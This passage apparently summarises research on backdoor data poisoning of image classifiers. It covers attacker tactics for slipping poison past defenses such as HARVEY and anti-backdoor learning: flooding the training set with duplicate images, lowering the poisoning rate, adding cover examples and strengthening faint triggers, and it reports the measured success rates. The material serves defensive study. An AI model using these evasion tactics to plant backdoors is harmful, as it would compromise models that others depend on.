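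### Speeding up clean images instead

An attacker can also hide the gap by adding clean images that the network learns as quickly as the poison. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY, which trains a reference model to recognize poison, against an attacker who filled part of the CIFAR-10 training set with copies of a single airplane picture. The copies share the same pixels and label, so they act much like poisoned examples without planting a backdoor. The attacker hopes HARVEY will learn to recognize the copies and miss the poison.

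This did not work against HARVEY. Across six attacks, the highest success rate was 2.57%, for WaNet, and the others were all below 1.2%. Almost no poison remained in the final training data, apart from 0.5% under WaNet. HARVEY doesn't remove a fixed number of suspects, so it can remove both the copies and the poison.

The copies caused HARVEY to remove more clean images. Mean clean accuracy was 91.3% when the copied image belonged to the target class and 89.6% when it didn't, compared with 93.5% in the ordinary tests. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of this drop in accuracy to the copies, which replaced varied clean images.

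The same trick could be more dangerous for anti-backdoor learning. If a few hundred copies of one airplane picture filled its isolated set, the network would unlearn that picture and keep the backdoor. This is a guess, because the tests covered only HARVEY. The attacker would also risk detection, since a simple search for duplicate images would find the copies.

### Paying in visibility

The easiest way to reduce the gap is to poison fewer examples, but this doesn't suit every trigger. When Guo and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3%, the patch attack's success rate fell by one percentage point, while that of the fainter Freq attack fell from 99% to 70%. A trigger that the network detects easily can work with few poisoned examples. The patch was also easy for people to see, and even at 0.3% the attack put 150 wrongly labeled pictures into the target class.

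Cover examples have a similar drawback, because the attacker has to alter more images than are counted in the poisoning rate. WaNet's decoys, for example, triple the number of altered images. Each extra image gives anyone inspecting the data another chance to notice the trigger, although cover examples look less suspicious because their labels are correct.

Faint, image-specific triggers can also need strengthening before they work by data poisoning alone. Guo and colleagues found that COMBAT, a clean-label attack that trains a generator to produce its triggers, succeeded less than 32% of the time at its published strength. Raising the strength more than twelvefold increased the success rate to 92%, but PGRL then reduced it to zero.
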